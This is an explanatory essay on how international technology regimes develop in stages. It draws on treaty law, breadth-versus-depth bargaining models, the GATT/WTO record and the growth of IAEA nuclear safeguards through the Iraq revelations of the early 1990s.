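# How International Technology Rules Develop: Early Trials, Later Adoption and Durability

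## What does it mean for an international regime to develop in stages?

International rules for technology cover matters as different as the inspection of nuclear reactors, the capital that banks must hold and the personal data that companies may send abroad. No world legislature exists to write them, so governments make them by agreement, usually a piece at a time. Often a few willing states start with a limited set of rules and revise it after some years of use, and other states then join them or copy what they have done. In *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, Bodansky and Diringer (2010) found this path common among trade, human rights and environmental agreements. They argue that arrangements grow as governments come to trust the arrangements and one another.

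This history raises two questions. How do states that took no part in the early trials come to adopt the tested rules? And does an arrangement that grew gradually last longer than one that states adopted whole? Both are hard to answer as they stand, because "gradually", "whole" and "last" can each mean several things.

### Regimes, treaties and non-binding rules

Political scientists use the term "regime" for the rules, procedures and bodies through which states govern one subject together. The standard definition, from Krasner (1982) in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which governments' expectations converge in a given area. The aviation regime, for instance, includes a founding treaty, a large body of technical standards and the United Nations agency that revises them. Koremenos, in *The Continent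 of International Law*, objects that the concept is so loose that scholars could call almost anything a regime, and studies treaties instead because a researcher can sample and compare them. This is a fair complaint about measurement, but a count of treaties would miss a good deal of gradual growth that happens outside treaty texts, in guidelines and inspection practice.

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that creates legal rights and duties under international law. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the same body of law applies whether the document is called a "treaty", "convention", "agreement" or "protocol", though "convention" usually means a formal treaty open to many states.

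A state becomes a party to a treaty in several steps. Negotiators first settle the text, and governments sign it. Signature does not normally bind a state to the treaty's duties, although a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty. The time between signature and ratification lets its government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that did not sign can usually join afterwards by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty typically enters into force once a set number of states have consented, and even then it binds only those states. Entry into force can take years; a 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations had still not reached it when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

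Some treaties leave most of the detail for later. A framework convention sets aims, institutions and procedures, and the parties then add specific duties in further agreements called protocols, each of which needs its own ratifications. The usual example is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol. According to the United Nations guide, this method makes treaties simpler and faster to conclude. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, is more cautious, noting that a protocol is still a treaty under the ordinary law of treaties and so is not in itself easier to negotiate. Where the method does help, it is probably because of the standing institutions and procedures. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, describes how a framework convention settles in advance who takes part and what the problem is, and then repeatedly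 exposes reluctant governments to new science and demands from other states.

Governments can also agree on rules without making them law. Such principles, codes of conduct and declarations are commonly called "soft law". Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, links their spread partly to the slowness of treaties among many states, which typically take decades and so suit fast-changing technology badly. Law can be harder or softer by degree. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe fully hard law as precise, legally binding and subject to some third-party authority; softer law relaxes at least one of these three features. A treaty can therefore be vaguer than a voluntary code. Bodansky and Diringer contrast the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, a binding treaty that requires states to promote the "wise use"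 of wetlands, with non-binding World Bank guidelines that specify in detail how to calculate compensation for an investor whose property a government has seized.

### Four things that can grow separately

Staged development means building a regime in steps. A complete regime, by contrast, has all its main obligations and procedures in its first agreement. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, draw a similar contrast between "big bangs", in which states jump from little cooperation to a great deal, and slower movement along three dimensions: who takes part, what the rules contain and how legally binding they are. Regimes for technology have a fourth dimension, the technical means of checking compliance. Bodansky and Diringer treat review of compliance as one part of a regime's strength, which works well enough for trade or human rights. But checking compliance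 with rules on a technology may depend on instruments and trained inspectors that do not exist when the rules are written, so it can develop well after the rest of the regime, or before it.

Growth in membership is the easiest kind of development to see. An agreement's breadth is the number of relevant states that belong to it. The postwar trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), began as a record of tariff bargains among 23 countries. An agreement's depth is how far it requires members to change what they would otherwise do, and states increase it mainly by changing the content of the rules. European and North American states did this under their 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution. Gehring recounts that they started with limits on sulphur dioxide and added protocols until the regime covered almost every important air pollutant.

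A rule's legal force can change while its content stays much the same. In the late 1980s, two voluntary instruments set out a procedure for exporters of hazardous chemicals and pesticides to obtain the importing country's informed consent before shipping. A 1998 treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, then made the procedure binding.

International regimes have introduced compliance checks at different stages of their development. Nuclear safeguards, which use records, reports and inspections to verify that nuclear material is not used for weapons, covered only a few reactors at first. In the air pollution regime, monitoring and research began before any state had a duty to cut emissions. The convention on trade in endangered species began in the early 1970s with rules but no system for dealing with states that broke them. Its members created a standing committee in 1979, which later began to review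 individual countries and recommend trade suspensions against persistent offenders. Bodansky and Diringer note that the treaty text does not specifically authorize that penalty.

The four can occur separately, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten states have laboratories with a machine that can assemble dangerous viruses, and they want to report these machines to one another. Under Plan A, all ten join at once but begin with a loose declaration. Under Plan B, three of them write a full treaty and leave it open to the other seven.

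| | Plan A, year 1 | Plan B, year 1 | Both plans, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Ten | Three | Ten |
| What states report | Number of machines | Machines, sales and accidents | Machines, sales and accidents |
| Legal force | Voluntary declaration | Binding treaty | Binding treaty |
| Checking | None | Inspectors visit laboratories | Inspectors visit laboratories |

By year ten, Plan A and Plan B would be indistinguishable. Plan A has all its members in year one, and everything else develops gradually. Plan B meets the definition of a complete regime because its first agreement contains all the main duties and procedures, but its membership grows in steps. Under Plan A, all ten governments learn together, but for some years nobody checks their reports. Under Plan B, the machines in seven countries go unreported at first, and those seven must later decide whether to accept rules they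 did not write. Both plans could be called "gradual", but we could infer rather little about one from evidence that the other works.

Bodansky and Diringer stress that regimes can stall or move backwards, as the European Community did in 1966 when its members limited the majority voting that their founding treaty provided for. Regimes also need not develop according to a plan. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, see deliberate choice, including trial and error, as the main force in the growth of institutions. GATT fits that view only in part. Governments meant it to sit beside a new International Trade Organization, but the United States refused to join, and the provisional agreement became the centre of the trade regime by default. So the first adopters of a rule, the states that apply it before most others, may be running an experiment or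 may simply have adopted it early. Either way, later adopters can draw on the record of its use.

### Speed, completeness and coercion

People who favour gradual growth often contrast it with the rapid imposition of a complete regime. That phrase combines three separate properties: how quickly the rules come into use, how much the first agreement contains, and whether states could have refused it and borne the consequences.

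More complete agreements tend to take longer to negotiate. Gehring borrows a distinction from economics between a "complete contract", which settles a matter so fully that the parties need no further decisions, and an "incomplete contract", which deliberately leaves some things open. Negotiators of a complete contract have to foresee more and trade off more issues at once. The law of the sea is the standard example. States adopted four separate treaties on it in 1958, with different memberships, then began a new conference in 1973 to cover everything in a single text, and did not adopt the convention until 1982. An incomplete agreement can give states a first set of working rules much sooner, even if the finished regime arrives later.

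A comprehensive regime can form without coercion. de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013), in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, observe that such regimes appeared mostly after the Second World War and again just after the Cold War, when one state or a few states with similar interests held power. They add that the United States led in the earlier period without dictating terms. Young (1982), in *Regime dynamics*, classifies regimes by how they arose, as spontaneous, negotiated or imposed orders. This is separate from how fast or how fully they arose.

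A gradual regime can put heavy pressure on latecomers. Ivanova, Di Leva and Scanlon set out one option for a plastics treaty in which willing countries write an ambitious text, bring it into force among themselves and leave it open for others to join. The treaty could also require members to demand paperwork that substantially matches its requirements from any trading partner outside it. Membership would grow step by step, as in Plan B, but a country that sells most of its plastic to members would have much less freedom to stay out in practice than in law.

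If a historical regime that was fast, complete and forced on its members later broke down, any of those three properties could be the cause, so the breakdown alone is not evidence that states should have started with fewer rules.

### Four measures of durability

Durability also has several parts: whether an agreement stays in force, whether its members stay in it, whether governments apply its rules in practice, and whether the regime adapts when conditions change.

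Survival of the agreement is the crudest of these. Gehring cites the "sleeping treaties" of early conservation law, including a 1940 convention for the Western Hemisphere and a 1968 one for Africa, which set up no bodies of their own to administer or update them. A treaty can also end while its regime prospers, as when states around the north-east Atlantic replaced separate agreements on dumping at sea and pollution from land with one convention covering both. Expiry may also be planned. In Koremenos's random sample of treaties, the typical agreement runs for a fixed term, as do more than 80 percent of the economic agreements.

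Keeping members is stronger evidence of durability, since the average agreement in the same sample allows them to withdraw. Even so, states can stay in an organisation but move an issue to another one. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of intellectual property, which the main patent-producing countries moved from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the World Trade Organization because the WTO had stronger enforcement.

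The third measure is conduct. For Krasner, a regime weakens when practice increasingly departs from its rules, even if the text is unchanged. The most familiar form is paper compliance, in which a state adopts a rule in law but does not apply it in practice. Gehring sees this on a large scale in human rights, where conventions list comprehensive duties that many governments do not carry out. Conduct is awkward to measure, however, because counts of violations do not compare well across different kinds of rules. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Justice, Equality, and the Robustness of International Regimes*, point out that a state can break a duty to scrap half its tanks by a certain date only once, but can break a duty to announce military manoeuvres every time it holds them.

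A regime's ability to adapt shows only under strain. Hasenclever and colleagues define a robust regime as one that withstands an outside shock, such as a recession or a collapse of trust between members, without losing its effectiveness. A regime can change its rules after the shock and still be robust if its members follow the new ones. For Krasner, new rules that serve the same principles and norms are a change within the regime, but new principles or norms create a different regime. Governments may disagree about which has happened. When trade rules gave poorer countries special treatment, rich countries regarded it as a temporary exception, while spokesmen for the developing world saw it as a new principle of redistribution.

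These measures can conflict. Suppose the ten states with virus-assembling machines never go beyond the voluntary yearly count. All ten might still belong after thirty years, largely because the arrangement requires nothing of them. If they add inspections instead, two may leave while the other eight accept real scrutiny of their laboratories. The first version does better on survival and membership but hardly changes what anyone does. Amendment rules create a similar tension. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment needs the consent of every party, which protects members from duties they never accepted but also lets any one of them block a needed change. Anyone who claims that one regime is more durable than another therefore has to specify the measure and how much each agreement requires its members to change.

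A fair test of gradual growth also has to allow for selection by including the agreements that stopped after their first step. A regime in its third stage has, by definition, survived the first two, so a list of famous long-lived regimes would be full of staged ones even if staging did nothing to help them.

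## Why would states begin with a small group?

A government that wants strict international rules on a technology has to decide early whom to invite. Reluctant states that help to write the rules will probably weaken them, but if only willing states write them, much of the world stays outside. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth and depth. A standard example is the plan to clean up the Mediterranean. According to a well-known 1996 account, quoted in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013), the plan failed because governments sought consensus. They dropped any meaningful restriction on dumping and provided no enforcement for the minimal targets that remained, and pollution increased. Members of the European Union have had the same argument about enlargement. Britain traditionally preferred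 more members and looser coordination, while France and Germany were wary of expanding before they had completed the monetary union (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008, *Choosing How to Cooperate*).

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) turned this intuition into a model in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They observe that many multilateral organisations start out much smaller than their designers eventually want. They argue that self-interested founders do this because admitting other states gradually can lead to deeper cooperation in the long run.

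### Admitting states one at a time

The model ranks states by how much cooperation they want. If the treaty limits pollution of a shared sea, for example, state 1 wants the strictest limit, state 2 a slightly looser one, and so on. The treaty sets a single level of cooperation for all members. Members vote on that level, and changing it takes a fixed majority. Over time, all the states come to want more cooperation.

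Under a two-thirds rule, a range of levels can be stable. This range, called the core in the model, contains the levels that no majority of the required size would vote to replace. With 31 states, two-thirds means 21 votes. If the treaty sits at the level state 10 prefers, the 21 states from 11 to 31 all want something weaker, so they can weaken it. At state 11's preferred level, only 20 states want something weaker, which is one vote too few. Likewise, only 20 states want something stronger than state 21's preferred level. The core therefore runs from state 11's preferred level to state 21's.

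Where a treaty ends up within that range depends on where it starts. States cooperate very little before any treaty exists, so a treaty open to all 31 from the beginning approaches the core from the weak end. Members tighten it for as long as 21 of them want to, which takes it to state 21's preference. As preferences move towards more cooperation, the treaty tightens only as far as state 21 prefers, while twenty members would like it to be stricter.

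Now suppose that states 1 to 5 create the treaty alone, at the level state 3 prefers, and then admit the remaining states one at a time, most willing first, until there are fifteen members. Newcomers want a looser treaty than the founders do, but they can loosen it only when two-thirds of all members agree. The votes then proceed in the following steps.

| Members | Votes needed | Core | Treaty level |
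|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | States 2 to 4 | State 3's preference |
| 6 | 4 | States 3 to 4 | State 3's preference |
| 9 | 6 | States 4 to 6 | State 4's preference |
| 12 | 8 | States 5 to 8 | State 5's preference |
| 15 | 10 | States 6 to 10 | State 6's preference |

Ten new members have moved the treaty only from state 3's preference to state 6's. Under simple majority voting, it would have moved to the preference of the middle member, state 8. If the same fifteen states had written the treaty together under the two-thirds rule, they would have reached the core from the weak end and stopped at state 10. A demanding voting rule makes the existing level hard to change, so it helps founders who set a strict level before others join and hinders those who start with a weak treaty and hope to tighten it later.

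Existing members also decide when to let a candidate in. They benefit when a new member cuts its pollution to the treaty level, but the new member also gains a vote that it can use to loosen the rules. If the vote would currently do them more harm than the pollution cuts would do good, they do better to wait, because the candidate's preferences are moving toward theirs and they can admit it later. They therefore admit a state only when its entry benefits them immediately, and states enter roughly in order of willingness.

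This depends heavily on the assumption that every state is slowly becoming keener to cooperate. If a reluctant government's views do not change, the members may never have a reason to admit it, and the group stays small. Membership itself does not change any state's views in the model. Other theorists have a separate reason for starting cautiously, because they treat the early years of an agreement as a chance to learn and renegotiate.

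### Two tests on real agreements

Downs and colleagues tested the argument on trade and the environment. The trade study covers 21 industrial countries and follows European enlargement to 1992, by which time the community had grown from six members to twelve. Stone and colleagues take the results to suggest that sequential growth explains the depth of European integration. But this evidence comes from one organisation, whose history also fits other explanations. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, cites a model by Pahre in which each new member can contribute to a good that all members share. In that model, cooperation deepens because the membership grows, and keeping states out early on would bring no advantage.

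In the environmental study, three researchers scored 20 agreements for depth, with 5 the highest possible score. The 13 agreements that were inclusive from the start averaged 1.62, while the seven that began with a smaller group and added members in sequence averaged 3.43. Those seven also grew from an average of 23 members to 94, so their depth did not depend on permanently excluding other states.

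The gap is large, but the sample is small, at 20 agreements, and the researchers who proposed the theory also did the scoring. A fairly modest bias would be enough to produce the result. If they had scored every sequential agreement one point too high and every inclusive one a point too low, the corrected averages would be 2.43 and 2.62, and the difference would disappear. There is no evidence that they did this, but independent coders would have made the finding much stronger.

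Even with perfect scores, the comparison could not show that starting small makes treaties deeper. Depth might instead cause the small start, whatever the founders intended, because an ambitious text deters most governments at first. Or the treaty's subject might explain both, since a few similar countries with a shared problem can more easily agree on a lot.

The study also cannot show which kind of agreement lasts longer, because Downs and colleagues left out agreements that were no longer in force and measured only the depth of those that remained.

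*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models an agreement to build up a shared good, such as climate protection, and finds that a small coalition can grow large over time. In this model, narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones. But the broad, short-lived agreements leave states better off overall, and no state worse off. So even if small groups did produce longer-lasting treaties, durability alone would not be a reason to prefer them.

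Downs and colleagues themselves regard security as the field least suited to gradual admission. This may be because a government will hesitate to scrap a weapon while the rival it fears most keeps its own, whereas a few countries that clean up their own rivers do some good even if the worst polluter stays away. A security agreement is often not worth having without the states that are reluctant to join.

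### When members can accept different duties

Gilligan traces the whole trade-off to the assumption that every member must accept the same level of commitment. If three states share a body of water and only two are committed to cleaning it up, those two can still agree on low limits for themselves when the third joins. The third state wants a high limit for itself but gains nothing from its neighbours' pollution, so its entry gives them no reason to pollute more. A treaty that sets low limits for the first two and a higher one for the third, though still below what it emits now, leaves all three better off.

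His formal model replaces voting with bargaining, because a state that loses an international vote can refuse to sign, and a state that has signed can cheat. Each state $i$ chooses a pollution level $x_i$. It has a preferred level $z_i$ for itself and would like everyone else to emit nothing, so its payoff is

$$U_i = -(x_i - z_i)^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} x_j^2$$

One state proposes a list of members and a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining goes to another round, possibly with a different proposer. The proposer therefore offers each of the others just enough to make signing as good as holding out, or a little more if a state would otherwise cheat later. If a member cheats, the others punish it by returning to their preferred levels for a time.

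Gilligan works through a case with five states. If left alone, four of them would each emit 1 unit, and the fifth, the reluctant one, would emit 2. State 1 makes the proposal.

| Pollution | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

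State 5 gets generous terms and cuts its pollution by only a third. That cut benefits the other states so much that state 1 can ask for much larger cuts from states 2, 3 and 4, and they still gain by signing. State 1 requires slightly less of itself. Without state 5, three of the treaty's four members would have made smaller cuts, and the water would have been considerably dirtier.

When Gilligan restores to the same model the requirement that all members accept one limit, the trade-off returns. That limit is then a weighted average of what the members want, so each reluctant member raises it, and in some cases no treaty can include everyone.

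The model's weak point is state 5's decision to sign. In the example, state 5 would be better off outside the treaty, where it would benefit from cleaner water while still emitting 2 units. It joins only because the model lets a single refusal stop the whole treaty, so if it refused, there would be nothing to free-ride on. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties usually enter into force without every relevant state. His model is a good argument that admitting reluctant states need not dilute an agreement, but a much weaker argument that those states would join.

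How far the objection applies to technology depends on the rule. States can easily take on different limits for anything they produce or hold in measurable amounts, such as an industrial chemical. For other rules, in Gilligan's words, a single policy is "the whole point". He means policies with network effects, which become more valuable to each user as more people use the same one. A passport chip has to work in every country's readers, and pilots crossing a border have to be able to talk to the controllers on the other side. Outright bans also leave little room for variation, because every state's limit is zero, although their deadlines can differ. Many regimes contain both sorts of rule. For example, inspectors could visit a country with one laboratory less often than a country with fifty, but both countries would need to report in the same format.

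Europe's experience shows that identical obligations can be awkward. When the members of the European Community adopted a common tariff on outside goods, some had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated. A single currency needs a single money supply, and governments discussed letting a core group adopt one first. As the Union grew more diverse, it moved in some areas from uniform rules to mutual recognition, under which members accept one another's standards. Gilligan suggests that this may have been a way to avoid the trade-off.

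The case for a small group is weaker than the voting model implies, though, when a standard has network effects. A few states may agree on one design more easily, but each new user makes that design more valuable to existing users. The founders therefore have good reason to admit anyone who will use it, even those unwilling to cooperate on other matters.

Stone and colleagues derive the same trade-off from a model without voting. The largest state chooses how much effort to demand from every contributor, knowing that some will stay out if it asks for too much. A very powerful leading state chooses a small coalition whose members contribute a lot, and it builds institutions, while a weaker one gathers a broader coalition and asks for less. In this model, a small beginning may reflect the distribution of power more than the founders' plans for growth. Gilligan had already objected to an earlier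 version because it required each member to give the same percentage of its national income, which again assumes identical duties.

### What puts states off, and what draws them in

Bernauer and colleagues examined whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. They coded 211 global environmental treaties for several features and counted how many states had ratified each by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. Treaties with specific numerical targets had about 30 percent fewer ratifications. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Treaties that offered technical or financial help to all members had 79 percent more ratifications, and those that offered it to developing countries had more than seven times as many.

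This suggests that states respond differently to different kinds of depth. Governments seem to mind precise targets more than checks on compliance, and assistance can outweigh their reluctance. The finding about checks needs some caution because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions, and they concede that most may be little more than nominal. A government has no reason to avoid an inspection system that it does not expect to be effective. They also note that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty at all, in which case the data would omit the strongest deterrent effects.

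Gilligan's explanation, that states sign demanding treaties when their own duties are lighter, is harder to check. In *Differentiation in Environmental Treaty Making*, Barros Leal Farias and Roger (2023) report that there had been little quantitative research on treaties that give developing countries different duties, because the clauses are complicated and data were scarce. They built a measure from the separate lists of developing countries that such treaties usually contain. The ozone regime is the best-known case of such differences.

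Members can also encourage outsiders to join by restricting trade with them. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015, finds that those with more trade restrictions went on to have more amendments and more new members. For example, members of the convention that manages Atlantic tuna restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The affected shipowners pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras and Panama were among those that reformed their fishing practices and joined. The study's finding is an association, so states may have put trade restrictions into agreements that were likely to grow anyway. Still, some regimes have gained both better rules and more members over several decades, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that members must always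 choose between the two.

### Breadth and depth in world trade

The trade regime is a weaker example of starting small than it first appears. GATT's original participants made up about 60 percent of the world's market economies and a larger share of world trade. Gilligan finds no sign that the founders kept anyone out for being too protectionist; India, one of the most protectionist states in the world, was an early member. Former colonies of members later entered almost as a formality. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) note that over nearly seventy years GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, completed eight rounds of negotiations and brought average tariffs on industrial goods below 4 percent, while membership rose to 161. The ninth round, which began at Doha in 2001, stalled.

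Lower official tariffs do not necessarily mean that the regime was still increasing trade. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) estimated how much more two countries traded when both were members, after allowing for the lasting features of each pair and each country's conditions in each year. Its main analysis uses more than 680,000 yearly observations of imports between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012. In 1948, GATT had ten members and raised trade between them by roughly 20 percent. By the mid-1960s, when it had about 60 members, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The WTO began in 1995 with 98 members and an effect of nearly 50 percent. That effect had also faded out by about 2005, when the WTO had some 148 members.

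These figures change with the statistical method. Under a stricter method, GATT had no detectable effect at any size, so there is no evidence that new members diluted it. The WTO's effect still declined as membership grew, and disappeared at some point above 125 members. Under a more lenient method, GATT's effect shrank as membership grew but never disappeared. The evidence of a trade-off is therefore more consistent for the WTO than for GATT. Even for the WTO, the estimates depend on comparing members with countries outside the organisation, and few of those remained by the late 1990s.

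Bearce and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to deciding by consensus. In the voting model, if every member has a veto, the core stretches from the most willing member to the least willing, and the rules can't be tightened until the least willing member agrees. Adding members can then only make tightening harder. The Uruguay Round did produce much deeper rules in 1994, but finishing it took eight years of talks and heavy pressure from the United States and the European Community.

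In the trade regime, the veto did not even protect the depth of cooperation that members had already agreed, although the model implies that it should. This was because governments replaced tariffs with other barriers that the rules did not cover, and because they could also use their vetoes against enforcement. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. The WTO ended that, but any member could still block the appointment of judges to its appeals body, which needs three judges to hear a case. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 only one judge remained.

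A theory about reluctant latecomers would not predict that the United States, the most powerful founder, would be the state to disable the WTO's appeals body. Goldstein and Sykes argue that the WTO had become too rigid compared with the original GATT, and that consensus, an activist appeals body and the requirement that members accept the negotiated agreements as a single package all eroded American support. The package requirement moved the regime closer to the identical duties that Gilligan warns about. Under the older GATT approach, governments bargain over tariffs and remain free to set domestic standards. *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger 2026) shows formally that the logic of this approach still holds when great powers are rivals.

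If founders plan to admit more states, the voting rule deserves as much attention as the list of first members. They can choose the rule freely while the group is small, but once many members have a veto, changing it requires the consent of the states that would lose by the change.

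## How did nuclear inspections grow from a few reactors to most of the world?

Nuclear inspections grew gradually, even though Downs and colleagues considered security the field least suited to gradual growth. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 and which some people now propose as a model for an AI agency. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not use that help for military purposes. Civilian and military uses are hard to separate because an ordinary reactor converts some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a government can extract from the spent fuel and use in a bomb. Much of an inspector's work is therefore accounting: how much material entered a plant, how much left it, and whether the difference makes sense.

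### The first rules

Before the agency had any rules, supplier countries safeguarded their own exports. The United States wrote safeguards clauses into the bilateral agreements under which it supplied reactors and fuel. Western suppliers spent years trying to agree on a common approach, but they disagreed, mainly over how intrusive inspections should be.

The agency's Board of Governors, a small group of member states that decides most safeguards questions, provisionally approved a set of rules and sent them to the conference of all member states in September 1960. The conference backed them by 43 votes to 19, with 2 abstentions. India, Indonesia, Ghana, Iraq and several of the Soviet Union's allies voted against, according to the IAEA (1960) roll call. The rules would apply mostly to countries that needed foreign help with nuclear technology. The vote was closer to permission for a trial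 than to a final settlement, because the conference also asked the Board to consider the objections, report every year and present the rules for review in 1962.

The Board adopted the system in January 1961. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), it covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, the material in them, and small research facilities. A large modern power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat. The agency would write procedures for other plants "as the probable need for them becomes evident" and review the whole system after two years in light of experience. The system excluded mines and ore-processing plants.

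A government with a reactor under the system had to submit the design, keep agreed records, send in regular reports and admit inspectors. If an unusual amount of material went missing, the government had to notify the agency within 48 hours. The number of routine visits depended on how much material could disappear unnoticed. Inspectors had to come often enough to keep the possible measurement error between visits to 0.2 kilograms or less of fissile material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. This meant at most one visit a year for a typical 2-megawatt research reactor and up to six for a 100-megawatt power reactor of a certain type.

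The IAEA's rules bound a state only after it signed a specific agreement, so the agency needed somewhere to apply them. The United States offered four of its own reactors for an agreed period: two research reactors at Brookhaven, an experimental one at Argonne and a power plant under construction at Piqua, Ohio. Inspecting them would give inspectors practice and show that the main supplier would accept what it asked of its customers, though it could hardly uncover a secret plan to acquire nuclear weapons, since the United States already had them. Eight countries, including Japan, Brazil and Norway, announced that they were negotiating with the United States to transfer the safeguards clauses in their bilateral agreements to the IAEA.

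Many other recipients had misgivings, and from 1961 to 1963 the Kennedy administration debated whether to persuade them to make the same change or use more coercive means. It generally chose persuasion, though countries that depended on American fuel had strong reason to agree either way. The transfer depended on the 1961 rules, which provided a common standard to which the United States could transfer its safeguards. Policymakers regarded the arrangement as a stopgap until governments could agree on disarmament, and did not foresee that the agency would become the inspector for an almost universal treaty.

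### From single reactors to whole countries

The 1961 text deliberately left out large reactors. The IAEA's director general had told the United Nations in December 1960 that nuclear power would probably become competitive first in larger plants, and the IAEA extended the system to large reactors in April 1964. The Board replaced the whole text with a revised system in 1965, then added plants that reprocess spent fuel in 1966 and plants that make new fuel in 1968. These additions let inspectors follow nuclear material through more of its life, including the stage at which a government would extract plutonium.

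Agreements under the 1965 system still covered only specified items, such as a particular reactor or a shipment of fuel. A country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and use its own resources to build another that they would never see.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed that gap for its members. It opened for signature in 1968 with an initial term of 25 years. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, but the five recognised nuclear powers did not. During the negotiations, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspections would disrupt their plants and expose industrial secrets while their American competitors were exempt. By late 1967 these objections had become a serious obstacle to the treaty.

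On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* calls the two offers instrumental in winning over the industrial countries. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance.

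The United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear states together, so carrying out their offers in full would have required the agency to double its safeguards budget to inspect countries that already had nuclear weapons. Australia proposed limiting full inspections to plants of advanced design or special commercial sensitivity. The American agreement took effect in December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. The United States listed more than 200 facilities, from which the agency first chose two reactors and a fuel plant. The United States could remove any facility that took on a national security role. The arrangement had almost no value as verification, but it served its purpose of addressing the commercial objection.

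Meanwhile, nearly 50 governments had worked out a model for the agreements that the treaty required. The Board approved it in 1971, and the official version appeared in 1972. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) covers its history. The model gave the agency the right and the duty to ensure safeguards on all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but its detailed procedures were much narrower. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to "strategic points" agreed with the government, inside facilities it had declared. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, but governments came to see such requests as confrontational and as requiring compelling evidence.

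### What Iraq revealed

Iraq belonged to the treaty and had an agreement of this kind. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, where it had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. After the 1991 Gulf War, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors far wider powers, and they found that Iraq had been running a weapons programme for years, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had also built plants elsewhere to enrich uranium, which means raising the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

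Iraq violated its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but Rosenthal and colleagues show that it had no duty to report many of its other activities.

| The 1972 rules | What Iraq did | The repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors routinely saw only agreed points in declared facilities | Ran secret work in neighbouring buildings | Access to the whole site (1997) |
| Uranium in its early stages of processing escaped inspection | Produced over 100 tons of ore concentrate for a secret plant | Information and access from mines to waste (1997) |
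| States reported a new plant up to 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Had large plants at an advanced stage of construction | Notice on the decision to build (1992) |
| Exporters did not report sales of nuclear equipment | Imported centrifuge parts and power supplies | Voluntary reports (1993), then compulsory ones (1997) |
| Work without nuclear material went unreported | Made and tested enrichment equipment | Reports on research and some manufacturing (1997) |

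Until then, no state with a treaty agreement under the 1972 rules had diverted a significant amount of declared material. But this was very little evidence about undeclared material, because inspectors barely looked for any. Staged development relies on experience to reveal what needs fixing. Here, almost twenty years of experience failed to reveal the largest gap because the agency was testing only the part of the system that worked.

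The agency was partly at fault because it rarely used its right to recheck the design of plants already in operation and did not systematically review published information. Other governments also withheld information from the agency. In the year before the war, several were tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases of enrichment equipment without giving the agency evidence of them, and at least one suspected an undeclared site at Tarmiya. Even if a government had tipped it off, the agency might not have been able to justify a special inspection.

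Two other cases arose at almost the same time. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. When North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, the Board reported it to the Security Council. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary, and in 1993 it disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The agency learned in South Africa how much access it needs to check that a declaration is complete, although the government there wanted inspectors to believe it.

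### Voluntary reports and field trials

The IAEA's Board of Governors began with changes that needed no new treaty. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections, adding that it expected them only on rare occasions, and called on governments to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them.

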